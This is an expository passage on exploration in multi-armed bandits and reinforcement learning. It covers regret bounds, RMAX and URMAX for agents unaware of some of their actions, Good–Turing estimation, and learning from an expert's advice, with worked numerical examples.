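With $K$ actions and $T$ choices, the best possible worst-case loss grows as $\sqrt{KT}$. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) reports that no strategy can beat this order and that MOSS was the first algorithm proved to reach it. The lower bound on trials suggests where the rate comes from. Telling apart payoffs that differ by $\varepsilon$ takes about $K/\varepsilon^2$ choices, so a difference of $\sqrt{K/T}$ can go undetected for all $T$ choices. Losing that much on each choice adds up to $\sqrt{KT}$.

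For ten actions and a million choices, leaving out constants and logarithms, the best rate gives a regret of about 3,200 and explore-then-commit gives about 21,500. The better rules have lower regret because they don't fix the number of trials in advance. They stop trying an action once its record is clearly bad and continue to compare the good ones.

These are worst-case rates, and over a short horizon a cruder rule may do better. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study an agent that takes each action once and then always picks the action with the highest score

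$$\frac{\text{successes} + \alpha}{\text{trials} + \beta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act as imaginary successes and trials. In the earlier example, one button always pays ½ and a better one pays 1 three times in four. Without the imaginary results, the person never pressed the better button again if it first paid 0. With $\alpha = \beta = 3$, the better button's score after that 0 is 0.75. The steady button's score starts at 0.875 and falls to 0.71 by its fourth press, so the person goes back to the better button.

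Zhou and colleagues split the regret of such an agent into the loss from settling on a worse action, which grows with the horizon, and the loss from taking longer to give up on poor actions, which does not. Stronger regularisation (larger $\alpha$ and $\beta$) exponentially reduces the chance of settling on a worse action but delays the agent's judgement. Accepting a small chance of permanent error can therefore reduce total regret over a fixed horizon. In their simulations, well-tuned versions matched or beat leading algorithms, including Thompson sampling. The tuning matters because the formulas behind it describe a limit of heavy regularisation and closely matched actions.

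### More actions than choices

A person with six thousand buttons and five thousand presses cannot try every button, even if each button's payoff never changes. They can instead try a random sample and keep the best button in it. The chance that $n$ random presses all miss the top fraction $\rho$ of buttons is about $(1-\rho)^n$. For the top 1%, 299 presses bring this chance below 5%. The formula does not depend on the total number of buttons, so 299 presses would work equally well on a panel with six million.

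Whether the top 1% is good enough depends on how the payoffs are spread. If many buttons pay nearly as much as the best, the person loses little by settling for one of them. If a single button pays 9 and the other 5,999 pay nothing, a sample of 299 contains the valuable one only about 5% of the time.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, work out the best rate when exactly $A$ of the $K$ actions share the highest payoff and payoffs are noisy. Their agent draws a random subset and runs a standard algorithm such as MOSS on that subset alone. With a thousand actions, of which a hundred are best, and a horizon of 10,000 choices, their rule draws 94 actions. The chance that all 94 are inferior is at most one in 20,000, so on average this accident costs no more than half a point. Apart from logarithmic factors, the resulting regret is

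$$\frac{K-A}{\sqrt{KA}}\sqrt{T},$$

and no rule can improve on it by more than such factors. In the example this comes to about $2.8\sqrt T$, compared with $32\sqrt T$ if only one action were best.

However, the agent has to know $A$ at least roughly to choose the right subset size. Ji and colleagues prove that if a rule is tuned for $A$ best actions but only $B$ exist, with $B$ much smaller than $A$, its regret is larger than necessary by a factor of about $\sqrt{A/B}$. Tuning for a hundred when there is only one raises the regret about tenfold, and no better design avoids this increase. The good rate also holds only on average over runs. Any rule that achieves it must have a non-vanishing chance of losing an amount of order $\sqrt T$, even when nearly all actions are best and the average loss is tiny.

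With infinitely many actions, researchers imagine that nature draws each new action's average payoff from a distribution, which they call the *reservoir*. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) notes that the shape of the reservoir near its top sets the best achievable rate, a line of work that goes back to a 1997 paper by Berry and colleagues. Suppose a random action comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible payoff with probability about $\varepsilon^\beta$. (This $\beta$ describes the reservoir and has nothing to do with the imaginary trials above.) Pilliat (2025), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, gives the known rate for the shortfall of the action an agent finally recommends after $t$ trials, which is the larger of

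$$\frac{1}{\sqrt t} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{t^{1/\beta}}.$$

The first term comes from noise and would be there even with two actions. The second is there because actions close to the best are rare. After $t$ draws, the best action drawn typically has an average payoff about $t^{-1/\beta}$ below the highest possible, however accurately the agent measures it. If average payoffs are spread evenly, $\beta$ is 1 and 10,000 trials leave a shortfall of about 0.01, mostly from noise. If $\beta$ is 4, only one action in ten thousand is within 0.1 of the highest average payoff, and the same number of trials leaves a shortfall of about 0.1.

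An agent that doesn't know the reservoir can't tell in advance whether to sample widely or to test a few actions closely. Pilliat's algorithm therefore varies the breadth of its search at random. At step $t$ it draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1, considers only the first $t^U$ actions on its list, rounded down, and takes the one with the highest optimistic estimate. At step 10,000, a draw of ¼ limits it to 10 actions and a draw of ¾ to 1,000. It recommends the action with the highest pessimistic estimate, so an action with one lucky result is unlikely to be chosen.

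The algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of the known rates without information about the reservoir, and it works even when the reservoir has no highest payoff. But the proof contains a constant above a billion, so the guarantee is empty for any agent with fewer than a billion choices. A practical version did well in Pilliat's simulations. Pilliat measures only the quality of the final recommendation, and cites a proof that no algorithm can adapt to an unknown reservoir in this way when the aim is to maximize total payoff.

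Average payoffs may also change over time, as in *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025), where an agent either draws a new action or repeats an old one each round. Changes to actions it has never drawn do not hurt its performance, so it needs to monitor only the ones already in use.

### When actions change the state

So far each button has had one average payoff. Suppose instead that the panel has a lock that opens, and pays a point, after ten presses in the right order. The person learns nothing until the tenth press, when the lock either opens or resets. With six buttons there are $6^{10}$, or 60,466,176, possible sequences, and each failed attempt rules out only one. Trying each sequence once is still sound, but it could take that many attempts. In general, $K$ actions form $K^m$ sequences of length $m$, so adding two presses to this lock would multiply the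 number of sequences by 36.

If the lock also displays how many presses in a row have been right, and resets to zero as soon as a press is wrong, each wrong press rules out one button in one position instead of one complete sequence. With five wrong buttons for each of ten positions, the person can make at most fifty mistakes, so they will open the lock by the fifty-first attempt. The maximum number of attempts falls from $K^m$ to $m(K-1)+1$.

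A display helps only if the agent uses it. An agent that presses at random, without remembering what worked, needs about 73 million presses on average to get ten right in a row, even with a display. The agent reduces that number by repeating the known part of the sequence to get back to the first unsolved position, and experimenting there.

RMAX, the optimistic algorithm mentioned earlier, does this systematically for any environment in which the agent can observe the state. Brafman and Tennenholtz devised it after Kearns and Singh found an algorithm with a similar guarantee. Halpern and colleagues described its steps. It works with state-action pairs, such as "the third button when the display shows four", and assumes that the list of actions is complete.

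1. Fix a number of visits $N$. A pair counts as known once the agent has taken that action in that state $N$ times.
2. Build a model in which every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward forever.
3. Work out the best plan in this model and follow it for a set number of steps, or until another pair becomes known.
4. When a pair becomes known, replace its imaginary outcome with the recorded frequencies and rewards, and return to step 3.

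On the lock, a button always has the same effect in a given position, so $N = 1$ is enough. At the start, the model gives every button in every position the maximum payoff. Suppose the person presses the first button with the display at zero, and it stays at zero. The model now records that this press changes nothing, so the other five buttons have higher estimated payoffs. The person tries them until one moves the display to one. All six buttons are untried in that position, so the best plan is to press one of them. If that press resets the lock, the model already contains the way back to one.

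There are 60 pairs. Reaching an untried one takes at most nine known presses, and fewer for the early positions. Over the whole lock, the person needs at most 330 presses to learn every pair. The model is then correct, and the best plan is to open the lock over and over. RMAX exhaustively explores pairs instead of whole sequences. It tries all 60 even if it opens the lock early, because opening the lock gives only one point per ten presses, less than the imaginary state that gives a point every time.

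When effects are random, the proof of the guarantee has two cases. If the agent's current plan is unlikely to reach an unknown pair, the model is accurate along nearly the whole route. The plan was the best in a model that overestimates everything unknown, so it must be nearly the best in reality. If the plan is likely to reach an unknown pair, the agent soon gains another visit to one, and the number of such visits is limited because each pair needs only $N$. The agent therefore comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable average payoff, with probability above $1-\delta$, in a time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the *mixing time* $\tau$. The mixing time is how long a policy has to run before its average payoff comes close to its long-run level. If the agent doesn't know $\tau$, it tries 1, 2, 3 and so on.

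"Polynomial" can still be expensive. With $|S|$ states and a maximum reward $R_{\max}$, the formula for $N$ contains the term

$$\left(\frac{4|S|\tau R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^3.$$

For ten states, $\tau = 10$, a maximum reward of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 64 billion visits to each pair. The advantage over blind search appears on longer locks, where the polynomial grows far more slowly than $K^m$. The number of states can also grow exponentially. A machine with twenty on-off switches has over a million states, and a bound that is polynomial in the number of states is little help to an agent that must visit each one separately. The lock is also easier than an environment with traps, because every mistake leads back to the start and the agent can try again.

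Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference between the two locks in more general terms. If an agent knows only that its environment belongs to some finite class, the bound on its errors grows in proportion to the number of environments in the class, and in general no better bound is possible. The class for the lock without a display has 60,466,176 members, and each failure eliminates one. In a Markov decision process, the corresponding bound grows with the number of states, ignoring logarithmic factors. Sunehag and Hutter get a similar reduction for classes that combine a small number of *laws*, each describing part of an environment. Sixty laws of the form "with the display at four, the third button is right" are enough to describe every possible lock with a display, and one press can test one of them.

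### How far optimism should go

RMAX assigns the same high initial value to every untried state-action pair, so it tries nearly all of them. An agent with some prior knowledge can be more selective. Sunehag and Hutter give the example of one option with a reward between 0 and 0.3 and another with a reward between 0.7 and 0.8. The first could never be worth choosing, but some algorithms would pick it during a phase of pure exploration because its reward is more uncertain. An optimistic agent judges each option by its best case, so it would not try the first option, but it would try a third with a reward between 0.2 and 0.85.

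This last preference is harder to defend. If every value in the range is equally likely, the third option yields 0.525 on average and the second yields 0.75, so an agent maximising expected payoff on a single choice would take the second. Sunehag and Hutter reply that the choice is one of a long series in an unknown environment, and they loosen the usual axioms of rational choice to allow for it. An agent that could plan its entire life at once would not need the looser axioms, because its calculations would already include the value of what it learns. Most agents can plan only a short way ahead, and maximising expected payoff over that period leaves them exploring too little, which optimism partly corrects.

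### Using structure among the actions

The state display helped because the person could learn about many sequences from one press. When actions are similar, trying one can also provide information about others, even if there is only one state.

The simplest way for an agent to need fewer trials is to know how its actions are ordered. *Reinforcement learning techniques for Outer Loop Link Adaptation in 4G/5G systems* (2017) concerns a mobile network that must find the setting whose average result is closest to a target, knowing that the results fall steadily from one end of the list to the other. Median elimination would treat the settings as unrelated and try each one. Without noise, an agent could try the middle setting, see whether the result is above or below the target, and discard half the list. By repeating this, it could search a thousand settings in about ten trials.

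Suppose the panel has a dial instead of buttons, with settings from 0 to 1, and that the payoff changes by no more than the distance the dial moves. Without noise, trials at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are enough to find a setting whose payoff is within 0.1 of the best, because every setting lies within 0.1 of one of the five. This holds whether the dial has a hundred positions or a million. But each additional dial multiplies the number of trials by five. With ten dials, and payoffs that change by no more than the largest movement among them, the same method needs $5^{10}$ trials, nearly ten million.

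Payoffs that are linear in a few features avoid even this growth. Take twenty switches, each of which adds or subtracts a fixed amount when it is on. There are $2^{20}$ settings, a little over a million, but an agent can work out the payoff of every one from 21 trials, one with all the switches off and then one for each switch on by itself. Linearity also helps when payoffs are noisy. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports that when payoffs are linear over a $d$-dimensional cube, the best worst-case regret is of order $d\sqrt T$. For twenty switches that is $20\sqrt T$, compared with about $1{,}024\sqrt T$ for the best guarantee available to an agent that treats every setting as a separate action.

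All of this depends on the structure being real. In the original example with six buttons, imagine that the person can press either one or two at a time. If they assume that payoffs add up, they need only six trials to conclude that the best choice is the second and fourth buttons together, for 5 + 9 = 14 points. They press that pair and get 14. Because every press matches their prediction, they never try the second and fifth buttons together, which would give 50 points, and they lose 36 points on every press from then on. Trying all six buttons and all fifteen pairs would have taken 21 trials and found the 50-point pair.

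A wrong assumption about how actions are related does less harm when it makes an action look better than it is, because the agent tries the action and can discover the error. If the fourth and second buttons had interfered with each other and produced no reward, the person would have noticed on the first attempt and could have dropped the assumption. When the assumption makes an action look worse than it is, the agent never tries the action and so never discovers the error. A narrow peak between two tested settings of the dial goes unnoticed for the same reason.

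Ji and colleagues review earlier work on whether an agent can discover the right structure as it goes along, and find results on both sides. In some problems where the agent must also take account of changing circumstances, it can cope with an unknown amount of error in its model about as well as if it knew the amount. But when nearby settings have similar payoffs and the agent doesn't know how similar, no algorithm does as well as one with that information. Their own result is also negative, since they find that no algorithm does as well without knowing the number of best actions as one that knows it.

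Random checks offer partial protection. If payoffs are steady and a model is wrong about 1% of the actions, 299 trials of randomly chosen actions have a 95% chance of exposing an error. If the model is wrong about only one action in 6,000, 299 trials have a 5% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires 5,700 trials.

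## Actions the agent has not yet discovered

An agent that may not know all of its actions can't tell when it has tried them all, unlike the person with six thousand buttons, who can see where the list ends. How the agent should look for the rest depends on what counts as an action.

### What belongs on the list

A list of everything the agent can do may include actions it doesn't know about. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, describes an agent who believes that her alternatives are A and B, when in fact they are A and C. Both B and C have a higher expected payoff than A, but it would be unfair to call her irrational for not doing C, which she doesn't know about, or B, which she can't do. Schwarz therefore separates her objective options, meaning every act that some decision open to her would bring about, from the subjective options whose expected payoffs she compares. An exhaustive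 explorer has to work from its subjective options, although its action set corresponds to the objective ones.

The way an agent describes an option also matters. Suppose someone finds a bush whose fruit might be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. If "eat a blueberry" were on the list, it would look excellent, because the description rules out poisoning. The entry should be "eat a berry from this bush", which leaves open whether the berry is poisonous. In the same way, the person at the panel can list "press the fourth button" but not "press the button that pays 9", even though these turn out to be the same act.

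Several philosophers conclude that options are decisions, because an agent can be surer of what it decides than of what its body then does. In *Options for Decision Theory*, Mullen (2018) argues that an agent's options are typically the decisions it is certain it can make, so its own perspective determines what they are. If so, pressing the second and fifth buttons together is not yet an option for someone who has never thought of it, and that person has tried every option after pressing each of the six buttons on its own.

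Schwarz thinks that requiring certainty is too strict. An experienced marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle is choosing among thousands of slightly different settings of his joints. He has no description for most of them, so it is hard to say what he could be certain of. Schwarz instead treats options as bare labels, one for each internal state that can control the agent's behaviour, and lets the agent learn what usually follows from each.

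Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, illustrates this with a robot that chooses among commands $X_1, X_2, X_3, \ldots$ Choosing $X_2$ normally raises the left arm, but next to a wall it presses the arm against the wall. The robot's database holds these regularities, and its designer can let it assume that every command is available. The robot therefore has a complete list of commands from the start and is ignorant only of their effects, which it can learn by trying them.

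However, almost everything worth doing takes more than a single command. Walking across a room takes a long sequence of them and, as with the lock without a display, there are far too many sequences to try. Halpern and colleagues give the example of Honda's Asimo, a humanoid robot with more than twenty degrees of freedom. Its designers can program it by hand to walk on level ground, but they can't do this for every surface, such as uneven rocks. With twenty joints and ten positions for each, there are $10^{20}$ postures, nearly all of them useless, and trying one per second would take about three trillion years. The designers know the space of possible movements, but it makes sense to say that they haven't discovered how to get the robot across the rocks.

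A mathematician is in a similar position. Every proof is an English text, so a mathematician could in principle list all proofs by listing texts. In practice, mathematicians look for techniques instead, and their idea of what there is to search changes as they learn.

For some agents, even the long list may not exist. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei and his game controller with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on and has no well-defined channels for input and output. The usual method for choosing well takes a function from actions to payoffs and returns the action with the highest payoff, but Emmy has no such function. If her world also contains a copy of her, her decision may happen in two places, and it is unclear whether the second counts as something she does. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as an open problem. The results that follow assume that a definite set of actions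 exists and that the agent does not yet know all of them.

### A model of searching

Halpern and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to cover this situation. In their *MDP with unawareness*, the agent starts out knowing some of the states and, in each of those, some of the actions. It can only take actions it knows. In every state it also has an action called *explore*, which never changes the state. Exploring reveals either an action the agent didn't know it had there or nothing. It may have its own payoff, which is at least as high when it reveals an action as when it doesn't. In chess, exploring corresponds to thinking, which uses up time on the clock if it turns up no new move.

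To avoid confusion with trying known actions, call each use of the explore action a search. The chance that a search succeeds is the discovery probability $D(j,t)$, where $j$ is the number of undiscovered actions in the state and $t-1$ is the number of searches that have already failed there. Halpern and colleagues assume that $D$ does not fall as $j$ rises, since more missing actions should make it easier to find one. How it changes with $t$ depends on what the agent is looking for:

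- Somebody hunting for the power button on a new phone has a limited surface to check, so each failure makes success on the next attempt more likely.
- Somebody looking for a proof becomes discouraged, and $D$ falls.
- Somebody testing random points in a fixed space has the same chance every time.

The agent can learn to play *near-optimally* if, for any small margin $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ its average payoff eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable with the full action set. Halpern and colleagues ask when this is possible.

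### A search that may never succeed

Their central example has one state and two actions. The agent knows the first action and its payoff $r_1$. It also knows that exactly one other action exists and that this action pays $r_2$, which is more. All it lacks is the action itself. Searching pays nothing, and the discovery probability is

$$D(1,t) = \frac{1}{(t+1)^2},$$

that is, ¼ on the first search, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third. The chance that $t$ searches all fail is the product of the separate chances of failure. Each factor splits in two,

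$$1-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2} = \frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{k+2}{k+1},$$

and when the factors for $k = 1, 2, \dots, t$ stand side by side, nearly everything cancels:

$$\left(\frac12\cdot\frac32\right)\left(\frac23\cdot\frac43\right)\cdots\left(\frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+2}{t+1}\right) = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}.$$

The probability that the action is still missing is always more than 50%. It is 75% after one search, 54.5% after ten, and 50.5% after a hundred. An agent that searches forever has a 50% chance of finding the action, including a 45.5% chance of finding it in the first ten searches.

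A cleverer strategy doesn't help, because the agent already knows everything except the missing action. Its expected payoff per choice can't exceed $(r_1+r_2)/2$. If the known action were the 9-point button and the missing one the 50-point combination, the limit would be 29.5 points.

### The dividing line

Whether a search is hopeless or promising depends on the sum of the discovery probabilities. In the example, the infinite sum $\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\cdots$ is about 0.645. Halpern and colleagues prove that if $\sum_t D(1,t)$ is infinite, an agent can learn to play near-optimally. If the sum is finite, then in general it can't, because for some fixed $c>0$, no algorithm gets within $c$ of the best payoff in every environment consistent with what the agent knows.

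The negative half needs some side conditions. There must be undiscovered actions, and the highest possible payoff must exceed what the agent can earn with the actions it knows, since otherwise it loses nothing by missing the rest. $D(1,t)$ must also be below 1 for every $t$. Someone checking a hundred places for a switch that is certainly in one of them has discovery probabilities of 1/100, 1/99, and so on up to 1 on the last attempt. These sum to only about 5.2, but the person always finds the switch.

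The last condition concerns the number of states. With two or more states, the agent can't rule out that some state is missing exactly one action and that this action is the one that matters, so $D(1,t)$ is the right quantity. With a single state and $j$ missing actions, $\sum_t D(j,t)$ has to be finite, because the chance of finding the valuable action on a given search could be as high as the chance of finding any missing action.

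The result holds even for an agent that knows all the states, the total number of actions, the effects and payoffs of the actions it has, and the highest payoff available. The positive half requires only the discovery probabilities and what the agent is initially aware of.

The sum decides the matter because it pins down the chance of total failure. Write $S$ for the sum of the discovery probabilities over the searches so far, and suppose none of them exceeds $c$, a number below 1. Then

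$$(1-c)^{S/c} \;\le\; P(\text{every search fails}) \;\le\; e^{-S}.$$

If $S$ grows without limit, the right-hand side goes to zero and the agent eventually finds what it is looking for, but if $S$ levels off, the left-hand side stays above zero and the agent may never find it. In the example, $c$ is ¼ and $S$ approaches 0.645, so the final chance of failure is between 47.6% and 52.5%, and its exact value is 50%.

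When the sum is infinite, the time the agent needs depends on how fast the sum grows. With $D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)$, the chance that $t$ searches all fail is exactly $1/(t+1)$, so reducing it to $\delta$ takes about $1/\delta$ searches. If the sum grows only as fast as $\ln(\ln t + 1)$, the required time is exponential in $1/\delta$. Halpern and colleagues prove lower bounds of both kinds on the time any algorithm needs. They conclude that in robotics, engineers should design the actions themselves where automatic discovery would take exponential time.

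### When knowing the number of actions helps

Knowing how many actions exist makes no difference to what is possible, provided that more missing actions never make discovery harder. Halpern and colleagues give a counterexample without this assumption. Let $D(j,t) = 1/(t+j)$, so that each additional missing action lowers the chance that a search finds any of them. The chance that $t$ searches all fail is then $j/(t+j)$.

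An agent that knows there are at most $k$ missing actions can search until it is confident that none remain. With $k = 10$, if any action is still missing, the chance of 190 failed searches in a row is at most 5%. Without a limit on the number of missing actions $j$, no number of failures is enough, because a hundred failures in a row have about a 1% chance with one missing action but a 90% chance with 900. In the example, worlds with more actions also have better ones, so an agent with the same record could be earning a tenth or a hundredth of what is possible.

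Halpern and colleagues call it strange for discovery to become harder when there are more undiscovered actions. That does seem unusual, though a large set of actions can take longer to make sense of than a small one.

### How long to search before giving up

Their algorithm, URMAX, adapts the optimistic learner RMAX to this setting. It treats searching as one more action in each state, with unknown and therefore attractive results. After enough searches in a state, it changes the payoff it assigns to searching there to minus infinity, so it never searches there again. "Enough" is

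$$K_0 = \text{the least } M \text{ for which } \sum_{t=1}^{M} D(1,t) \ge \ln\frac{4N}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is an upper limit on the number of states. By the right-hand inequality above, $K_0$ searches in a state with something left to find all fail with probability at most

$$e^{-\ln(4N/\delta)} = \frac{\delta}{4N}.$$

Over $N$ states this adds up to at most $\delta/4$. The rest of $\delta$ covers errors in estimating what the known actions do.

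For a single state, the required sum is $\ln 80 \approx 4.38$ at $\delta = 0.05$ and $\ln 800 \approx 6.68$ at $\delta = 0.005$. This gives the following numbers of searches:

| Discovery probability | $K_0$ at $\delta = 0.05$ | $K_0$ at $\delta = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 every time | 439 | 669 |
| $1/(t+1)$ | 121 | 1,220 |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | none | none |

With a constant discovery probability, reducing the risk tenfold takes about 50% more searches. With $1/(t+1)$ it takes ten times as many, and a further tenfold reduction would take 12,209 searches. This second searcher starts with much better odds (½ on the first attempt, ⅓ on the next) and needs fewer searches at the lower level of confidence, but each failure makes the next success less likely. In the last row the sum never exceeds 0.645, so no number of searches lets the agent stop with the required confidence.

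If the sum grew as $\ln(\ln M + 1)$, reaching 4.38 would take about $2\times10^{34}$ searches. Adding states has a similar effect to lowering $\delta$. With 1,000 states and $\delta = 0.05$, the constant searcher needs 1,129 searches per state and the $1/(t+1)$ searcher needs about 122,000 per state.

On the panel, where payoffs are steady and there is only one state, the same idea extends the procedure for exhaustive exploration:

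```
until K0 searches in a row have failed:
    take any untried action and record the outcome
    if none is left, search for a new one
from then on:
    repeat the action with the best recorded outcome
```

The agent must restart its count of failed searches after each discovery, because $K_0$ searches guarantee only one discovery. Each restart adds another risk of stopping too early. If up to $k$ actions may be missing, replacing $\ln(4N/\delta)$ with $\ln(4Nk/\delta)$ keeps the total risk from increasing. For ten missing actions and a constant discovery probability of 0.01, this raises the required number of consecutive failed searches from 439 to 669.

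URMAX doesn't need to be given the number of states, the number of actions, the highest payoff or the mixing time. It starts with low guesses for all four and computes a policy. If it then finds more states, more actions or a higher payoff than it guessed, it starts again with better guesses. Otherwise it follows the policy long enough that the poor payoffs during the next round of exploring will barely affect the average, then raises every guess by one and repeats. Once the guesses are high enough, the policies it computes are probably good, but it can't detect when this happens, so the cycle never ends. The agent comes within $2\varepsilon$ of the best achievable payoff in time polynomial in $K_0$, the true numbers of states and actions, the mixing time and $1/\varepsilon$.

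An agent that knows an upper bound on the number of states can stop searching after a fixed number of tries. Without a bound, it has to keep returning to the search, because raising its guess for $N$ also raises $K_0$.

### What the model takes for granted

In the model, the most a search can do is lose the agent some payoff. At the panel, someone who could be earning 9 points a press would lose 3,951 points by making 439 searches that find nothing and pay nothing. The theorem is about average payoff over an unlimited horizon, and this loss does not affect that average.

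The assumption that searching leaves the state unchanged is more doubtful. In the model, the agent first discovers an action and then decides whether to take it. Thinking about a chess position works like this, but pressing random combinations of buttons doesn't, because the agent can find out that a combination does something only by pressing it. Halpern and colleagues give the example of learning to fly a helicopter, where the theorem guarantees success in polynomial time because the agent can divide the space of control inputs into finitely many points and examine them at random. But if the agent has to apply an input in flight to examine it, some searches will crash the helicopter.

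**The agent knows the discovery probabilities.** URMAX takes $D$ as an input, which Halpern and colleagues describe as the agent's subjective estimate. An agent with the wrong $D$ can stop searching with far too much confidence that it has found every action. Suppose it believes that each search has a 1% chance of success when the true probability is $1/(t+1)^2$. After 439 failures, it thinks there is a 1.2% chance that a missing action would have gone undiscovered, when the true chance is 50.1%.

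The error matters just as much when the agent judges whether any action is missing. If the agent initially thought there was a 50% chance of one more action, it now puts that chance at about 1%, when it should still be one in three. The agent can't detect the error from its record, because 439 failures look the same under both assumptions.

In some cases $D$ is easy to work out. Once the person at the panel thinks of pressing two buttons at a time, there are fifteen pairs to try. Random testing finds the 50-point pair with probability 1/15 per attempt, which gives a $K_0$ of 66, and trying the pairs in order takes at most fifteen attempts. Halpern and colleagues say that the theorem is good news wherever the space of potential actions is "finite and understood". But a person with such a space in mind has already done the difficult part. It is much harder to estimate the chance that another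 minute of staring at the panel will make someone think of pressing two buttons together.

**No discovered action is catastrophic.** URMAX takes each action it finds many times to learn its effects, so a single fatal one could ruin it. The theorem covers environments with fatal actions by lowering its standard. Halpern and colleagues score a policy by its long-run average reward from the worst possible starting state. If one state gives no reward and has no exit, every policy scores zero from there, so the best achievable score is zero and an agent stuck in that state counts as near-optimal.

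### Estimating what is left to find

An agent that doesn't know its discovery probability can sometimes estimate it from how often it finds the same things again. The method is called Good–Turing estimation, after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who devised it while breaking codes during the Second World War. If $n$ random searches have turned up $n_1$ actions exactly once, the estimated chance that the next search finds something new is

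$$\frac{n_1}{n}.$$

Suppose someone presses random combinations on a large panel 200 times and notes which useful combinations come up. They find fourteen, nine of them more than once and five only once. The estimated chance that the next press will turn up a new useful combination is 5/200, or 2.5%.

The reasoning is short. Let $p_a$ be the chance that a single search lands on action $a$. The chance that exactly one of $n$ searches lands on it is $n\,p_a(1-p_a)^{n-1}$, so the expected value of $n_1/n$ is

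$$\sum_a p_a(1-p_a)^{n-1}.$$

Each term is the chance that the first $n-1$ searches miss the action and the next one finds it. The sum is therefore exactly the chance that the $n$th search finds something new. The agent can use the method without knowing how many actions there are or how easy each is to find.

The estimate requires every search to be an independent draw with the same probabilities. A systematic search never finds the same action twice, so the estimate would always be high, even when few actions are left to discover. An agent that keeps searching the same area will get many repeats and a low estimate, regardless of how many actions lie elsewhere.

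Even when the draws are random, Good–Turing estimation doesn't supply what URMAX needs, because $K_0$ depends on how hard the next action would be to find *if there is one*, whereas $n_1/n$ also reflects the chance that there isn't. The estimate is zero when every action found so far has come up at least twice, but 200 searches would still have an 82% chance of missing an action that each search finds with probability 1/1000. The estimate also doesn't measure payoffs, and a rare action may be the most valuable. It is most useful to an agent checking whether its current way of searching is still productive.

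### Hearing about an action from somebody else

An agent is very unlikely to find some actions through any search it would think of making. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a farmer who has grown barley for several seasons and knows fairly well which seeds and fertiliser to use. One year the crop comes out deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus has infected it and that fungicide would have protected it. The farmer had never heard of either, and would probably not have thought of spraying the barley just from planting more of it.

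Their agent learns from its own trials and from an expert who can mention things it doesn't know about. In each round it observes some conditions, chooses a setting for each of its actions (apply fertiliser or not, for instance), and sees the outcome and the payoff. It builds a probabilistic diagram of which factors influence which, and uses this to choose. It picks an action at random in 30% of its trials.

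If two trials look the same to the agent but give different payoffs, the agent can infer that there must be some factor it hasn't considered. It can discover missing conditions and outcomes this way but not missing actions, because Innes and colleagues assume that the agent never takes an action it is unaware of. They note that this isn't always realistic, since someone might lean on a button without knowing it is there. Under the assumption, though, the farmer grew every past harvest without fungicide, so comparing those harvests could never reveal what fungicide does.

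The expert fills this gap with remarks such as, roughly, "in these circumstances it would have been better to apply pesticide and leave out the fertiliser". From this the agent learns that pesticide exists. The expert may introduce only one unfamiliar term in each message, partly because the number of possible diagrams grows very quickly when several new factors are introduced at once, and partly because human teachers also comment on one thing at a time.

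An expert's advice about what to do "in these circumstances" can mislead the agent, because the expert may be thinking of a season with many insects while the agent has noticed only the soil and the rainfall. If later advice seems to contradict earlier advice, the agent concludes that it is overlooking some condition and asks the expert what was different. It also questions the expert when payoffs vary in a way it can't explain, or when it doesn't know what a new factor affects.

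Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten randomly generated problems, each with seven actions, seven prior conditions and seven outcomes. All 21 factors were either on or off, which makes over two million combinations. The agent started out aware of one action and one outcome. Each run lasted for 3,000 pieces of evidence, and every message from the expert took the place of one trial. They ran each version of the agent 100 times on each problem and measured how far its final policy fell short of the best one, with payoffs ranging from 0 to 50. The results for the problems on which the standard agent did best and worst were:

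| Agent | Shortfall, best problem | Shortfall, worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Aware of all 21 factors from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Standard agent, aware of two | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Same, but discards more of what it has learned when a new factor appears | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Never revises its initial list | 1.85 | 3.05 |

The agent that kept to its initial list ended with a shortfall three to five times that of the standard agent. Their total points over the 3,000 steps differed much less. On the best problem, the standard agent earned 70,043 points and the fixed-list agent 69,541, a difference of less than 1%. Finding missing actions improved the final policy far more than it improved the total, and the better policy would need more steps to make up for the effort of finding them.

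More advice did not always help. In the standard set-up, the expert waited at least 50 steps between unprompted messages, and spoke only if the agent had chosen badly more than 90% of the time since the last one. A much less patient expert sent up to fifteen times as many messages. The agent's policy improved sooner, but its total payoff on the best problem fell to 48,726, because each message used up a trial, and its final policy was slightly worse.

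The fully aware agent often took three to eight times as long as the standard agent to compute its decisions. It knew about all 21 factors from the start, so it had to consider how they might be related before it had evidence about any of them. The standard agent discovered the factors one at a time and used what it had already learned to narrow down how each new one could relate to the others.

In a separate test on the barley problem, the agent with the fixed list soon stopped improving, while the standard agent came close to the best policy. In one run that Innes and colleagues examined, the standard agent never learned of weeds or insect infestation as separate factors. Instead, it linked the number of insects directly to the yield. An agent can therefore do well with an incomplete picture of its situation, as long as it knows the actions it needs.

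These results depend on an expert who knows every factor in the problem and always gives sincere and relevant advice. Innes and colleagues acknowledge that human teachers make mistakes, and leave them to later work. An honest expert can also be unaware of some actions. If the neighbour has never heard of fungicide, the farmer still has to search for new actions without guidance.

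## Actions that cannot be undone

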